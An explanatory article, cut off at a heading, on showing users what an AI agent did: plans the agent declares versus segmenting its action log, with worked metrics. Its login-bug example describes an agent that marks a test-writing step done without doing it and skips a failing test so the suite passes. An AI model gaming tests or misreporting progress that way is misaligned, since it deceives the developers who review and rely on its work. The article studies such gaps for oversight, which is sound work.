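# Agent-Declared Plans and Independent Segmentation as Ways to Show Users What an AI Agent Did

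## What it means to group an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and software tools to work toward a goal, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Agents repair software, search the web, fill in forms and run experiments. One task can take hundreds of actions, far more than most users will read, so interfaces commonly sort them into a few labelled groups and show the labels first. An interface can follow the steps the agent announced, or ignore them and divide the record based on the actions themselves. These two methods can give users quite different pictures of the same work.

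### Agents, tool calls and action logs

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, define a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own to meet a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. The programmer Simon Willison describes an agent as a language model, some tools, and a bounded loop. *TrajMark* (2026), a paper on tracing the ownership of agent records, describes how the loop runs in a coding agent. The program observes the state of a repository (a project's folder of code), gets the next decision from the model, runs a tool, stores the action and its result, and then repeats these steps.

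A tool call is one such request, a short piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and its inputs, for instance a file reader and the name of a file. The model cannot open the file itself, so the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. Some tools only fetch information, and others change things. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) compares them to sensors and effectors, since one tool may look up the weather while another plots the data and saves the plot to the user's disk.

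The action log is the time-ordered record of an agent's tool calls, commands and clicks, with their results. Research papers usually call it a trajectory. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that the agent writes the plan and final report for a working session, while the surrounding software records the log as the calls go out. This makes the log valuable as evidence, because the agent cannot leave a tool call out of it by failing to mention the call. The log is not completely independent of the agent, however, since the agent chooses the wording of its commands and of any notes it saves.

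### Why the raw log is too long to review

Many sessions sound manageable when measured by their number of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, found that a typical session had about four user instructions and that each instruction led to around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100. The median was 59 actions in the 5,115 sessions for which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a final report with a log.

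Most of a log's length comes from what accompanies each action: the contents of the files the agent opened, the output of the commands it ran, and its own commentary. The 3,973 coding-agent logs measured in *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) averaged 35,664 lines and about three million characters. But the number of lines is a poor guide to how much the agent did. Runs of Claude 4 averaged about 2,000 lines under one agent framework and about 145,000 under another, although the shorter logs contained more distinct actions. Jyu and colleagues also gave five people a plain command-line log viewer and asked them to find runs with particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. Together they got 2 of 25 answers right. The group was tiny and the tasks were search puzzles that suited the graphical viewer being tested, so the result is better evidence about finding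 things in a log than about understanding one.

Users can also take a long time to understand what an agent did. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who leave agents working for periods ranging from under half an hour to more than 19 hours and return to a finished run. All 12 had difficulty working out what the agent had decided and why, and most said they needed an hour or more to make sense of the work.

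A reviewer who inspects only the finished product, and not the log, can miss some of what the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, give the examples of a command that deletes data and a file read that exposes a password or key. The resulting code can look the same whether or not these actions occurred. The agent's own closing summary is also incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that it mentioned about one action in eleven.

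Grouping is a compromise between the full record and a summary. The reader sees a few labels and can open any of them to see the actions underneath. Grouping still has a problem that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran into when testing such displays in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. A list detailed enough to expose an error is too long to read, but shortening it can hide the error. How well grouping works therefore depends heavily on where the labels come from.

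### Declared and inferred groupings

A declared plan is the list of steps that the agent announces before or during the work. A list that a developer or user gives the agent is an instructed plan, which shows what someone wanted from the agent. A declared grouping files the logged actions under the steps of the declared plan. Magentic-UI, the interface to a web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, does roughly this. The user sees the planned steps and can open each one to see the actions taken under it.

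To build such a display, the interface needs an attachment rule that decides which step each action appears under. A simple rule uses timing, so whatever the agent does while step 3 is marked as in progress goes under step 3. A reader who trusts a declared grouping is therefore trusting both that the agent described its steps honestly and competently and that the rule put each action in the right place. The agent may never have said anything about a particular action, but when the interface places it under a declared step, the result looks like a specific statement of what that action was for.

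An inferred grouping comes from a segmenter, which may be a program, a statistical rule or a language model other than the acting agent. The segmenter divides the log into pieces of work and names each one. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind that produces short names beginning with a verb, such as "diagnose authentication". The paper contrasts the tool with the profilers that programmers use to find slow code. Those profilers take their labels from the names of the program's functions, but an agent's log has no ready-made names for stretches of work, so the segmenter has to supply them. A reader who trusts an inferred grouping is trusting that the boundaries are sensible and that each name fits the actions it covers.

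A declared grouping starts from a list of steps and assigns actions to them, so a step can be empty or can contain actions from different parts of the log. An inferred grouping usually starts from the actions and divides the sequence at certain points, so every segment is an unbroken run of at least one action. If an agent declares a step but never carries it out, a declared grouping can therefore show that step with no actions, while an inferred grouping of this kind doesn't show that anything is missing.

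### Actual, stated and apparent purpose

Neither agent-declared plans nor independent segmentation directly shows an agent's reasons, even though labels such as "find the cause" or "diagnose authentication" read like reasons. The agent's actual purpose can differ from its stated purpose and from its apparent one.

The actual purpose of an action is whatever objective in the agent's computation led to it. Philosophers have long made a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes the reasons that favour an action to a well-informed, impartial observer from the reasons that the person acting takes to favour it and is guided by. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on how to study deception in language models, draws on a related point from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A reason can make perfect sense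 of an action without being the reason someone did it, because the reason someone acts on must be among the action's causes. The paper applies this causal test to models, which doesn't require deciding whether a model is conscious.

The stated purpose of an action or step is the purpose the agent gives for it in writing. It can differ from the actual purpose even when no one intends to mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed to trust a model's self-explanations, observes that a model explains an answer by running a further computation when it already has the answer. This computation isn't guaranteed to draw on whatever produced the answer, and may only build a plausible story. The argument applies most directly to explanations written afterwards. A plan written in advance can influence later actions, because its text ordinarily stays in the conversation that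 the model reads before choosing them, but this doesn't show that the plan influenced any given action.

An action's apparent purpose is what an observer would think it was for, judging by the action, its result and the actions around it in the log. This judgement depends mostly on context. Jyu and colleagues note that the same command to run a project's tests can be part of locating a bug when it comes before an edit, and part of checking the repair when it comes after. Because apparent purpose depends on the observer's judgement, two segmenters can label the same stretch of log differently without either making an obvious mistake.

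A declared grouping shows the agent's stated purpose, as filtered through an attachment rule, while an inferred grouping shows its apparent purpose. The log can establish whether a test ran or a file changed, but not the agent's actual purpose. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, reading more transcripts would not help, because when an explanation omits a factor, the text alone does not reveal whether the model used it, and finding out requires examining the model's internal computation. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that summaries for code reviewers should label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation and keep it separate from what the tool outputs show.

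### An example: the login bug

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login bug. The agent declares four steps: (1) find the cause, (2) write a test that reproduces the bug, (3) patch the code, (4) run the tests. A test, in this sense, is a small program that checks whether some part of the software behaves as it should, and a test that reproduces a bug fails for as long as the bug is there. The log of the run has ten actions:

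1. Search the code.
2. Open auth.py, the file that handles logins.
3. Open settings.py.
4. Edit auth.py.
5. Run the existing tests. One fails.
6. Install a package, that is, add outside code that the project can use.
7. Run the tests again. The same one fails.
8. Edit the test file so that the failing test is skipped.
9. Run the tests. All pass, with one skipped.
10. Commit, which saves the changes to the project's history.

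In this example, the interface files each action under the step the agent had marked as in progress. The agent ticked step 2 without acting on it and kept step 4 open until after the commit. A segmenter has read the log without seeing the plan, and the edit in action 4 changes when a login session expires. The two displays appear below, lined up against the log.

| Actions in the log | Declared grouping | Inferred grouping |
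|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | ✓ Find the cause (3 actions) | Inspect login code |
| none | ✓ Write a test that reproduces the bug (0 actions) | no segment |
| 4 | ✓ Patch the code (1 action) | Edit session expiry |
| 5–9 | ✓ Run the tests (6 actions, including the commit) | Get the failing test to pass |
| 10 | filed under "Run the tests" | Commit |

Action 8 shows how much an action's stated, apparent and actual purposes can differ. In the declared display, its stated purpose is to run the tests, although the agent never said this about the edit and the edit runs nothing. Its apparent purpose is to get rid of the test failure, since the tests failed both before and after the package installation and passed right after the edit. Its actual purpose could be any of several. The model may have considered the failing test outdated and irrelevant to the login bug, or it may have been trying to get a clean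 result by any available means. The ten actions would look the same in either case.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, and found that when reviewing finished work they often assumed the agent's plan accurately described what it had done, took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, and skimmed the rest. A developer with those habits would see four ticks in the declared display and conclude that the agent had found the cause, written a test that captures the bug, patched the code and confirmed the patch. But no such test exists, and the last run passed only after the agent had disabled the failing test. A developer who looked at the counts would have some warning, because one ticked step contains no actions and "run the tests", which sounds like a single command, contains six.

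From the inferred display, the same developer would learn that the agent looked around the login code, made one change, spent half of its actions on a failing test, and committed. This is closer to what the agent did, and it makes the trouble with the test easy to see. The display could still give false reassurance, because "Get the failing test to pass" describes an aim, and a quick reader will probably assume the agent achieved it when the test never passed. The reader also would not notice that the agent never wrote the test it had promised, because the display does not include promises.

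Both displays also leave unclear whether the patch broke the test. The agent ran no tests before action 4, so the test may already have been failing. Estes and colleagues propose extracting such facts for reviewers, including whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit and whether it changed a check between runs. For the login bug, the agent saw no failure before its first edit and did change a check between runs, but a reader of either display would have to open the groups to find this out.

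## Grouping actions under the steps the agent announced

To group actions under the steps an agent announced, an interface needs the plan in a form that software can read. A numbered list in an ordinary message is awkward because the interface has to infer which lines are steps and whether the agent has finished them. Developers of coding agents have therefore given the model a planning tool, which it calls the same way it calls a file reader. The call sends the interface a list of steps without changing the user's project. It also leaves a copy of the list in the conversation, which the model reads before its next action.

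### From a tool call to a checklist

The planning tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is named `update_plan`. In the version that OpenAI's *Initial planning tool (#1753)* introduced, every call contains the whole plan and an optional explanation. Each item has the text of a step and a status, which is pending, in progress or completed. For the login bug, the agent might make this call after reading the two files:

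```json
{
  "explanation": "auth.py sets the session length; settings.py does not.",
  "plan": [
    {"step": "Find the cause", "status": "completed"},
    {"step": "Write a test that reproduces the bug", "status": "in_progress"},
    {"step": "Patch the code", "status": "pending"},
    {"step": "Run the tests", "status": "pending"}
  ]
}
```

The interface shows the list as a numbered checklist, with a green tick for a completed step, a yellow arrow for the one in progress and a grey circle for a pending one. It prints the explanation as a note above the steps. A progress bar, 20 characters wide, shows the share of steps completed, regardless of how much work each step involves. In the login-bug run, the bar would reach three quarters right after the agent edited auth.py, with six of the ten actions still to come.

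Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds and updates steps one at a time. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model adds a step with TaskCreate and changes its status or deletes it with TaskUpdate. Two other tools let the model read the list back. Claude Code assigns each step an ID only after the model has asked to create it, so a developer who wants to display a checklist must get the ID from the result of the call and match it to the step's text. A program that prints only the requests can show that task 3 is complete, but not what task 3 was.

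Other interfaces receive plans through the Agent Client Protocol, a shared format for messages between agents and the programs that display their work, such as code editors. The protocol's *Agent Plan* defines a message whose entries each have a description, a priority (high, medium or low) and one of the same three statuses. Whenever anything changes, the agent must resend the complete list, and the receiving program must replace the old one. The agent may add, remove or reword entries while it works.

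Replacing the list keeps the display simple but makes it hard to follow a step over time, because the entries have no IDs. If "Patch the code" becomes "Patch session handling", the message doesn't show whether the agent reworded a step or dropped one and added another. The program may then be unable to place the actions it had filed under the old wording. The original `update_plan` list has the same weakness, but Claude Code's step IDs avoid it.

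A proposal by the contributor anna239, completed on 20 November 2026, extended the protocol so that agents can show several plans at once, each with an ID, remove a plan they have abandoned, and send a plan as formatted text instead of a list of entries. Individual steps still have no IDs. A plan sent as formatted text has no separate status for each step, so the interface has to work out progress from the wording. The proposal advises agents to leave finished plans on the screen because a finished plan "still shows what the Agent did". This is true only if the agent set the statuses correctly, and the finished plan for the login bug would show a reproducing test that the agent never wrote.

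### The rules Codex gave its models

In all three formats the model decides when to change a status, so the quality of the checklist depends on what developers tell the model to do. In its first instructions for `update_plan`, OpenAI told the model to write a short list of one-sentence steps at the start of the task and to keep exactly one step in progress until everything was done. When the model finished a step, it had to mark that step completed and the next one in progress. If the plan changed, it had to send the revised steps with an explanation. It also had to leave out of the plan anything it could not do itself, such as merging its changes into the main project.

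OpenAI's *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)* made the rules stricter. The model was never to move a step straight from pending to completed, or to mark several steps completed together after the fact. If its understanding of the task changed, it had to update the plan before continuing. By the end, it had to complete every step or explicitly cancel or defer it. Such specific rules suggest that OpenAI had seen models mark steps completed late or in batches, although the change gives no figures for how often.

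The new instructions also conflicted with an older passage that OpenAI left in place a few lines above them. That passage lets a model mark all the steps completed after carrying out the whole plan in a single pass, which is the batch completion that the new rule forbids. A smaller problem was that the original tool had no status for a cancelled step. To record a cancellation, a model had to delete the step or mention the change in the explanation, and marking the step completed was easier.

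These are all instructions to the model, and the original display code did not enforce them. It showed whatever statuses the model sent, even two steps in progress at once, and did not check steps marked complete against the commands the agent had run.

### Deciding which step an action belongs to

None of the three formats lists the actions that belong to each step. An interface that groups actions under steps therefore needs its own rule for assigning them, and that rule determines what a reader can conclude from the grouping.

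Attachment by time, which files each action under the step then in progress, is the easiest rule to build. It needs only the agent's status changes, so it works with any of the formats above. If the agent always keeps exactly one step in progress, every action between the first plan and the moment the last step is ticked off falls under exactly one step. Attachment by time guarantees nothing more, because it considers only when an action happened and ignores its content.

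In the login-bug run, the six actions under "Run the tests" include the commit and the edit that disabled a failing test. Neither was part of the plan, but the display has no place for unplanned actions. An action could appear outside the steps only if it happened while no step was in progress, and the rule of keeping exactly one step in progress prevents that.

The result also depends on when the agent updates its plan. Suppose the agent performed the same ten actions but left "Find the cause" in progress throughout and ticked all four steps at the end, as the older Codex passage permits. Attachment by time would then put all ten actions under "Find the cause". The table compares both cases with a display in which the agent itself labels each action with a step or "none".

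| Action in the log | By time, with statuses changed during the work | By time, with every step ticked at the end | By label, if the agent labels accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Search and read files | Find the cause | Find the cause | Find the cause |
| 4. Edit auth.py | Patch the code | Find the cause | Patch the code |
| 5, 7, 9. Run the tests | Run the tests | Find the cause | Run the tests |
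| 6. Install a package | Run the tests | Find the cause | Run the tests |
| 8. Skip the failing test | Run the tests | Find the cause | None |
| 10. Commit | Run the tests | Find the cause | None |

Shorter delays in updating the plan do less damage but are harder to notice. If an agent edits auth.py before updating its plan, the edit appears under "Find the cause", where a reader would expect only searching and reading. Parallel work is also hard to group, because the protocol's plan message allows more than one step to be in progress. When two steps are open, the interface has to pick one for each action or show it under both.

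Attachment by label does not depend on timing. Each tool call would carry an extra field in which the agent names the step that the action serves. Unlike attachment by time, this guarantees that the agent made a statement about each action when it took it. The agent could also return to an earlier step, or work on two steps at once, and the display could still group its actions by step. But a label can be wrong. If the agent labeled the edit that skips the failing test "Run the tests", the display would look the same as it does under attachment by time, although the agent, rather than the interface, would be responsible for the claim.

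The list of possible labels needs a "none" option, because an agent that must choose among four steps will file every action under one of them, even actions that fit none. Steps also need stable IDs, such as those Claude Code's task tools provide, so that labels still match if the agent rewords a step. None of the three plan formats defines a step label for ordinary actions, so a developer would have to add this field to each tool and accept a little more text in every call.

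The third possibility is to run each step as a separate unit of work, as Magentic-UI does. This is the Microsoft research prototype that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied. A coordinating agent drafts a plan, which the user can edit before approving. The coordinator then works through the steps in order, sending an instruction for each to a specialised agent, such as one that operates a web browser or one that writes and runs code. When the specialised agent responds, the coordinator checks whether the step is complete. It may then move on, send another instruction or revise the plan. The interface can show each action under its step because the software tracks which step it is executing.

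This resembles attachment by time because both rules depend on which step is current, but they differ in what makes a step current. In Codex, a step becomes current when the model reports that it has moved on, and nothing prevents the model from working on something else. In Magentic-UI, the current step determines the instruction that the specialised agent receives, so the software guarantees that every action filed under a step followed an instruction to carry out that step. Skipping a step unnoticed is also harder, because the coordinator has to take up each step and judge it complete before going on.

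Executing each step separately does not guarantee that every action served its step. A specialised agent told to run the tests could still edit the test file, if its tools allowed that, and the edit would appear under "Run the tests". A stricter executor could withhold the editing tool during that step. The coordinator also relies on a language model to judge when a step is complete, and that judgement can be wrong. Finishing each step before starting the next also makes the system less flexible, which suits debugging badly because programmers often learn the cause of a bug by trying to fix it.

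### What a user gains from a plan made in advance

The main advantage of a declared plan is that it can exist before the agent acts. GitHub (2026) built a planning mode for its Copilot command-line agent around this. Copilot asks the user about scope and design, and the user then reviews the plan in a panel and tells Copilot to start. GitHub says the aim is to catch misunderstandings before the agent writes any code. In the login-bug case, a developer reading the four steps could add a fifth, or an instruction to leave the existing tests alone. A grouping inferred from the log could show the skipped test only after the agent had skipped it.

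But the user has this chance to revise the plan only if the agent waits. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.1 asked for a quick plan before the first tool call, but also told the model to go ahead and make the change unless the user had asked for a plan or was still discussing ideas. A user watching the screen could interrupt, though the work would already be under way. A user who had left the agent running would first see the plan alongside the finished work, too late to revise it, and could only check it as a description of that work.

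Declared plans also cost little, because the acting agent writes them in a few short calls and no other model has to read the log. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update*, ran one task with Claude Code's task tools and again without them. The run with the tools took seven turns instead of five and cost $0.405 instead of $0.323. Ten of its tool calls only created or updated tasks. The difference was just eight cents, but it made the run about 25% more expensive, and the model wrote about two thirds more text. The overhead might well be a smaller share of the total on longer work, but one task isn't enough to tell.

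A plan can also contain reasons that the log lacks. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.1 require the model to tell the user when it departs from what it said it would do, for example when it promised to write a helper (a small reusable piece of code) but made a direct edit instead. The log would contain the edit, but without the plan a reader couldn't tell that the agent had intended something else. Codex's explanation field can likewise give the reason when a step disappears or the order changes. These reasons have the same limits as any stated purpose, but a reviewer can check whether they fit the log.

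Some tasks never produce a checklist. In sessions with the task tools, Anthropic expects Claude to create one for most work with three or more distinct actions, but Claude may skip it for very short requests. An interface that relies on declared plans therefore needs another way to show small jobs.

### The change of defaults in 2026

During 2026 the two companies stopped giving their agents these tools by default. According to the Claude Code change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic withdrew the task-tracking tools from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models on 14 August. Users can restore them with a setting. According to Anthropic's current documentation, only Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models have the tools by default, because newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". Anthropic advises developers to turn the tools on only when their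 own application reads the calls, either to record task activity or to draw a progress display.

*Agent IDE* (2025), a repository derived from Codex's code, contains OpenAI's change of 21 October 2025 that made the planning tool permanently available and removed the switches for turning it off. OpenAI reportedly reversed this the following year. *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, an article on a blog about Codex, dates the reversal to 31 August 2026 and cites OpenAI's code change #41744. Under the new default, the model sees neither the tool nor the standing instructions about planning. *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (2026), from the same blog, places the change in the version released on 1 September.

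The two articles effectively give a single account, and some of its details are unreliable. A diagram in the first shows the model updating one step by its number and marking it "done", whereas OpenAI's original code takes the whole list and uses "completed". The date and the change are easier to believe than the diagram because they are more specific and come with a reference to OpenAI's code.

The blog's explanation for the change in Codex differs from Anthropic's for Claude Code. Some teams connect Codex to an outside task tracker such as Jira or Linear. This gave the model two places to record progress, and it sometimes updated only one, so the on-screen plan and the team's task board disagreed. In automated runs, nobody was looking at the checklist, and the calls to update it used tokens for no benefit. Neither explanation concerns whether the checklists were accurate. The blog still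 recommends the tool for interactive sessions without an outside tracker, where a person is most likely to be reading the plan.

The change can be easy to miss in an interface that depends on these calls. *Codex CLI v0.152.0* warns that the model may stop sending plan updates without any error. A plan that the user approved beforehand can stay on the screen while its steps never advance. Agents without the tools still announce plans. Ishikawa notes that Claude explains its plan in prose and then proceeds. The reader can see that plan, but the interface receives no list or status changes, so it can't attach actions to steps by time. Another program would have to extract the steps from the prose and judge which actions carried them out.

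Over the same months, the Agent Client Protocol added support for several plans and formatted text, so editors can now display richer plans. But two of the best-known coding agents no longer produce a structured checklist unless someone asks for it.

### Plans written for display

From the beginning, planning tools served both the agent and the user. OpenAI's first instructions told the model to keep a plan so that it could follow its own progress, while a comment in the code that draws the checklist described the purpose as helping users follow along. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and a list of finished steps helps the model avoid repeating them. In other cases the plan is mainly for the user. The instructions added to the code editor Zed in *agent: Add update_plan tool* tell the model to use a plan to show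 that it has understood the task and to make complicated work easier for the user to follow.

Anthropic reports that newer Claude models can keep track of their work without a list. If so, a developer who turns on the task tools to draw a progress display is asking for a plan the model does not need, which makes the plan weaker evidence of why the agent acted. A step on the list is more likely to explain the actions that follow if the model relies on the list to decide what comes next than if it would have taken the same actions without it. The list may still affect the work, because a model that has just written "Write a test that reproduces the bug" may be more likely to write one.

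A plan for display may also be less accurate, because mistakes in it affect the agent's work less. An agent that depends on its checklist and wrongly ticks "Write a test" may later skip the test and produce a patch that fails. The same mistake in a checklist meant only for the user misleads the user but doesn't affect the agent's work. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, and it may be wrong, since developers can train and instruct models to report their progress accurately.

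Even a plan written only for the user is useful, because the user can read it before the agent acts. A user who sees "Patch the code" before any file has changed can ask what the agent intends to patch. Developers who want such a plan now have to request the tool, pay for the extra calls, and accept that their agent works under slightly different instructions from the one most people run.

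## Grouping actions by segmenting the log

A segmenter needs only the agent's log, so it can group the work of an agent that never sent a checklist. Deciding where one task ends and the next begins is difficult because the log lists individual actions without marking these boundaries. AgentPProf, the tool from Zheng and colleagues, shows how a segmenter can find the boundaries and how often people would put them in the same places.

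### Cutting the log and naming the pieces

AgentPProf assumes that each task occupies one unbroken stretch of the log, and that each subtask occupies a shorter unbroken stretch within it. The segmenter marks each point in the log where the work changes and gives every resulting interval a name of one to three words, starting with a verb. It then looks for further changes inside each interval, and stops when an interval reads as one coherent piece of work.

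In formal terms, the log is a sequence of steps T = (t₁, …, tₙ), and a segmentation is a set of named intervals over T that meets three conditions:

- One interval spans the whole session.
- Every step lies in at least one interval.
- Any two intervals are either completely separate or one contains the other.

The last condition rules out partial overlaps, such as one interval covering steps 3–6 and another covering steps 5–9. The intervals therefore form a tree, and each step has a single path of names from the whole session down to the smallest interval that contains it.

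The segmenter writes a path only where it changes, and the steps in between inherit the last one. Zheng and colleagues call these sparse marks. For the login bug, they might look like this:

```
step 1:  [fix login bug, inspect login code]
step 4:  [fix login bug, edit session expiry]
step 5:  [fix login bug, pass failing test]
step 8:  [fix login bug, pass failing test, skip test]
step 9:  [fix login bug, pass failing test]
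step 10: [fix login bug, commit changes]
```

The extra level at step 8 shows the edit that disabled the failing test. If the segmenter had missed that edit, step 8 would have inherited the label "pass failing test" and a reader would have seen nothing odd. Attaching actions by time has the same weakness, since it files each action under whatever was current. A segmenter can do better because it places the dividing points after reading what the actions did.

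For most of their tests, Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, as the segmenter. For each step, it received the prompt, the command and a summary of the output. The acting agent wrote some of this text, so the segmenter was only partly independent of that agent. The segmenter could reread the log and revise its marks before finishing. AgentPProf then checked that the intervals nested properly and covered every step, but it could not check whether the names were right.

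### One cause behind three failed runs

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with three failed attempts to set up a password-protected server for Git, the standard system for storing versions of code. Together, the attempts contained 489 operations (AgentPProf's term for recorded activities such as model calls and tool calls) and 4.6 million tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure and bill a model's work. A developer would want to know whether all three attempts failed for the same reason, but reading the logs would take hours.

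The segmenter named part of every run "diagnose authentication", which let AgentPProf add those parts together. They accounted for 21% of the operations, 37% of the elapsed time and 46% of the tokens. The agents had kept trying variations on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, without fixing the underlying credential problem. A display that only counts actions would understate how much of the time and tokens went to this work.

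Grouping by type of action would have hidden the problem. Of the 105 authentication operations, 102 had the type "run", as did 97 unrelated operations. A coarser set of types spread the authentication work across six categories. Zheng and colleagues suggest that checking the credentials early or limiting retries could save tokens on similar tasks, which is plausible but untested for this task.

Work can only be added up across runs if the same kind of work has the same name in each run, but a language model writing freely will vary its wording. On a larger set of 405 logs, the segmenter produced 3,895 different names, which AgentPProf reduced to 783 standard ones. The totals therefore also depend on which names the tool treats as equivalent. If it merged "diagnose authentication" with the name of unrelated login work, the total would be misleading even if the log was cut in all the right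 places.

### Scoring a segmentation against human stages

Those 405 logs came from CodeTraceBench, a collection of coding-agent runs with stages marked by people. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) assigned every step to one of five phases: checking the environment, installing dependencies, inspecting and debugging, patching, and verifying. Each unbroken block of steps in the same phase counted as one stage, so an agent that returned to an earlier phase began a new stage. The logs averaged about 52 operations and seven stages.

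Under these rules, an annotator might divide the login-bug run into seven stages: inspecting (actions 1–3), patching (4), verifying (5), installing (6), verifying (7), patching (8) and verifying (9–10). The commit fits none of the five phases, so this annotator groups it with the preceding test run. The simpler inferred display from the start of the report has four segments: actions 1–3, 4, 5–9 and 10.

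B-cubed (B³) measures how well two such groupings agree by comparing the two groups that contain each action. For an action a, let G(a) be the segmenter's group containing a, and H(a) the human stage containing a. Precision for a is the share of actions in G(a) that are also in H(a), and recall is the share of actions in H(a) that are also in G(a).

```
precision(a) = |G(a) ∩ H(a)| / |G(a)|
recall(a)    = |G(a) ∩ H(a)| / |H(a)|

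P  = average of precision(a) over all actions
R  = average of recall(a) over all actions
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

Low precision means the segmenter mixed stages together, and low recall means it split them up. F1 combines the two into one score, which is 1 when the groupings are identical. Van Heusden, Kamps and Marx (2022) describe a second convention, which calculates F1 for each item and then averages the results. The scores from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with the first convention.

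In the login bug example, the segmenter put action 9 in a group of five actions, and the annotator put it in a stage of two. Action 9 is the only action in both, so its precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1/2. Averaged over all ten actions, precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.90, which gives a B-cubed F1 of 0.72.

Boundary F1 compares the cuts themselves. If C is the set of positions where the segmenter cut the log and D is the set where the annotator did, then:

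```
boundary precision = |C ∩ D| / |C|
boundary recall    = |C ∩ D| / |D|
boundary F1        = 2|C ∩ D| / (|C| + |D|)
```

For the login bug, the segmenter cut after actions 3, 4 and 9, while the annotator cut after each of actions 3 to 8. Two cuts match, so boundary F1 is 4/9, or 0.44. The segmenter loses points on both measures mainly because it grouped actions 5–9 as "Get the failing test to pass", but a reviewer might find that group more useful than the five separate stages. Both scores measure agreement with one annotation, so a low score may only mean that the segmenter divided the work on a different principle.

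### Good groups with inexact cuts

On the 405 CodeTraceBench logs, the language-model segmenter agreed with the human stages better than any alternative that Zheng and colleagues tried.

| Method | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (Codex) | 0.793 | 0.736 | 0.764 | 0.480 |
| Statistical rule | 0.782 | 0.575 | 0.663 | 0.266 |
| Small language model, turn by turn | 0.557 | 0.792 | 0.650 | 0.257 |
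| Raw action type | 0.891 | 0.388 | 0.541 | not reported |
| Structure of the original calls | 0.975 | 0.249 | 0.397 | 0.259 |

The statistical rule uses no language model. AgentPProf's version scores each transition by how much more often the two neighbouring items occur together than chance would predict, then sets a cutoff automatically. Its precision was almost the same as the language model's, so its groups were about equally pure. Its recall was lower because it broke human stages into more pieces. Grouping by raw action type and keeping the original calls separate both split the log even further, producing very pure groups that are too small to summarize much.

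The best method had a boundary F1 of only 0.480. A slightly misplaced cut counts as a complete miss in boundary F1 but barely lowers B-cubed F1. Suppose an annotator divides 20 actions into two stages of ten, and a segmenter cuts one action too late, after action 11. Boundary F1 is 0, but B-cubed F1 is still 0.91 because 19 of the 20 actions are in the right group. Real transitions are often vague enough to cause such small differences. For example, if an agent runs a test, reads the error and edits the code, debugging could reasonably begin at any of those three actions.

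Extra cuts also lower boundary F1. The language model made 4,496 marks in logs with 2,948 human stages, or about 11 segments per run compared with seven. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to this finer division, and say that the segmenter mostly subdivided stages without merging unrelated work. That seems to be only part of the explanation. If the segmenter had found every human boundary exactly, the extra cuts would still have allowed a boundary F1 of about 0.77 over all the runs together, counting every mark after the first in each run as a cut. Many of its cuts must therefore have missed the human ones. Its B-cubed precision also implies that about a fifth of the segment around a typical action came from other human stages.

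A segment boundary that is one action off does little harm to a reader who wants the outline of a run, but it can matter a great deal to one looking for a single bad action, such as the edit that disabled a test. That action may end up under the neighbouring segment's label.

It is also unclear how high a segmenter could reasonably score. Li and colleagues had two people independently annotate 15% of their logs. Their agreement on which decision first led to a failure had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. That figure does not measure how often two people would start a stage at the same action, so a boundary F1 of 0.480 could be well short of human agreement or fairly close to it.

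### The reversal on desktop sessions

Zheng and colleagues gave the language model the same instruction for 287 sessions of ordinary desktop work, such as editing documents and changing browser settings. This time it did far worse than the statistical approach, with a B-cubed F1 of 0.448 against 0.786. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, scored highest, at 0.816.

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) studied why agents that operate desktop software are so slow. They grouped actions by hand, putting together those that could all be carried out from a single screenshot, since an agent could plan them with one model call. Clicking a text field, typing and pressing Enter would form one group, and a new group would begin when the next action depended on something that had just appeared on the screen. These groups are quite different from stages of work.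 Tasks averaged between 2.0 and 4.5 groups, depending on the application.

The segmenter, a language model, was meant to cut the log where the task changed, and a short desktop session may contain only one task. If a session has four human groups of equal size and the segmenter makes no cuts, precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and B-cubed F1 is 0.40. With three equal groups, F1 is 0.50. The actual score of 0.448 lies between these, as we would expect if the segmenter often left whole sessions uncut.

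People had also constructed the sessions to use as few steps as possible, so unlike real agent logs, they lacked the detours and failed attempts that a reviewer would want to find. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that statistical rules are better for desktop agents. It does show that a segmenter's score can depend on whether its definition of a group matches the annotators' definition.

### Choosing how finely to divide the work

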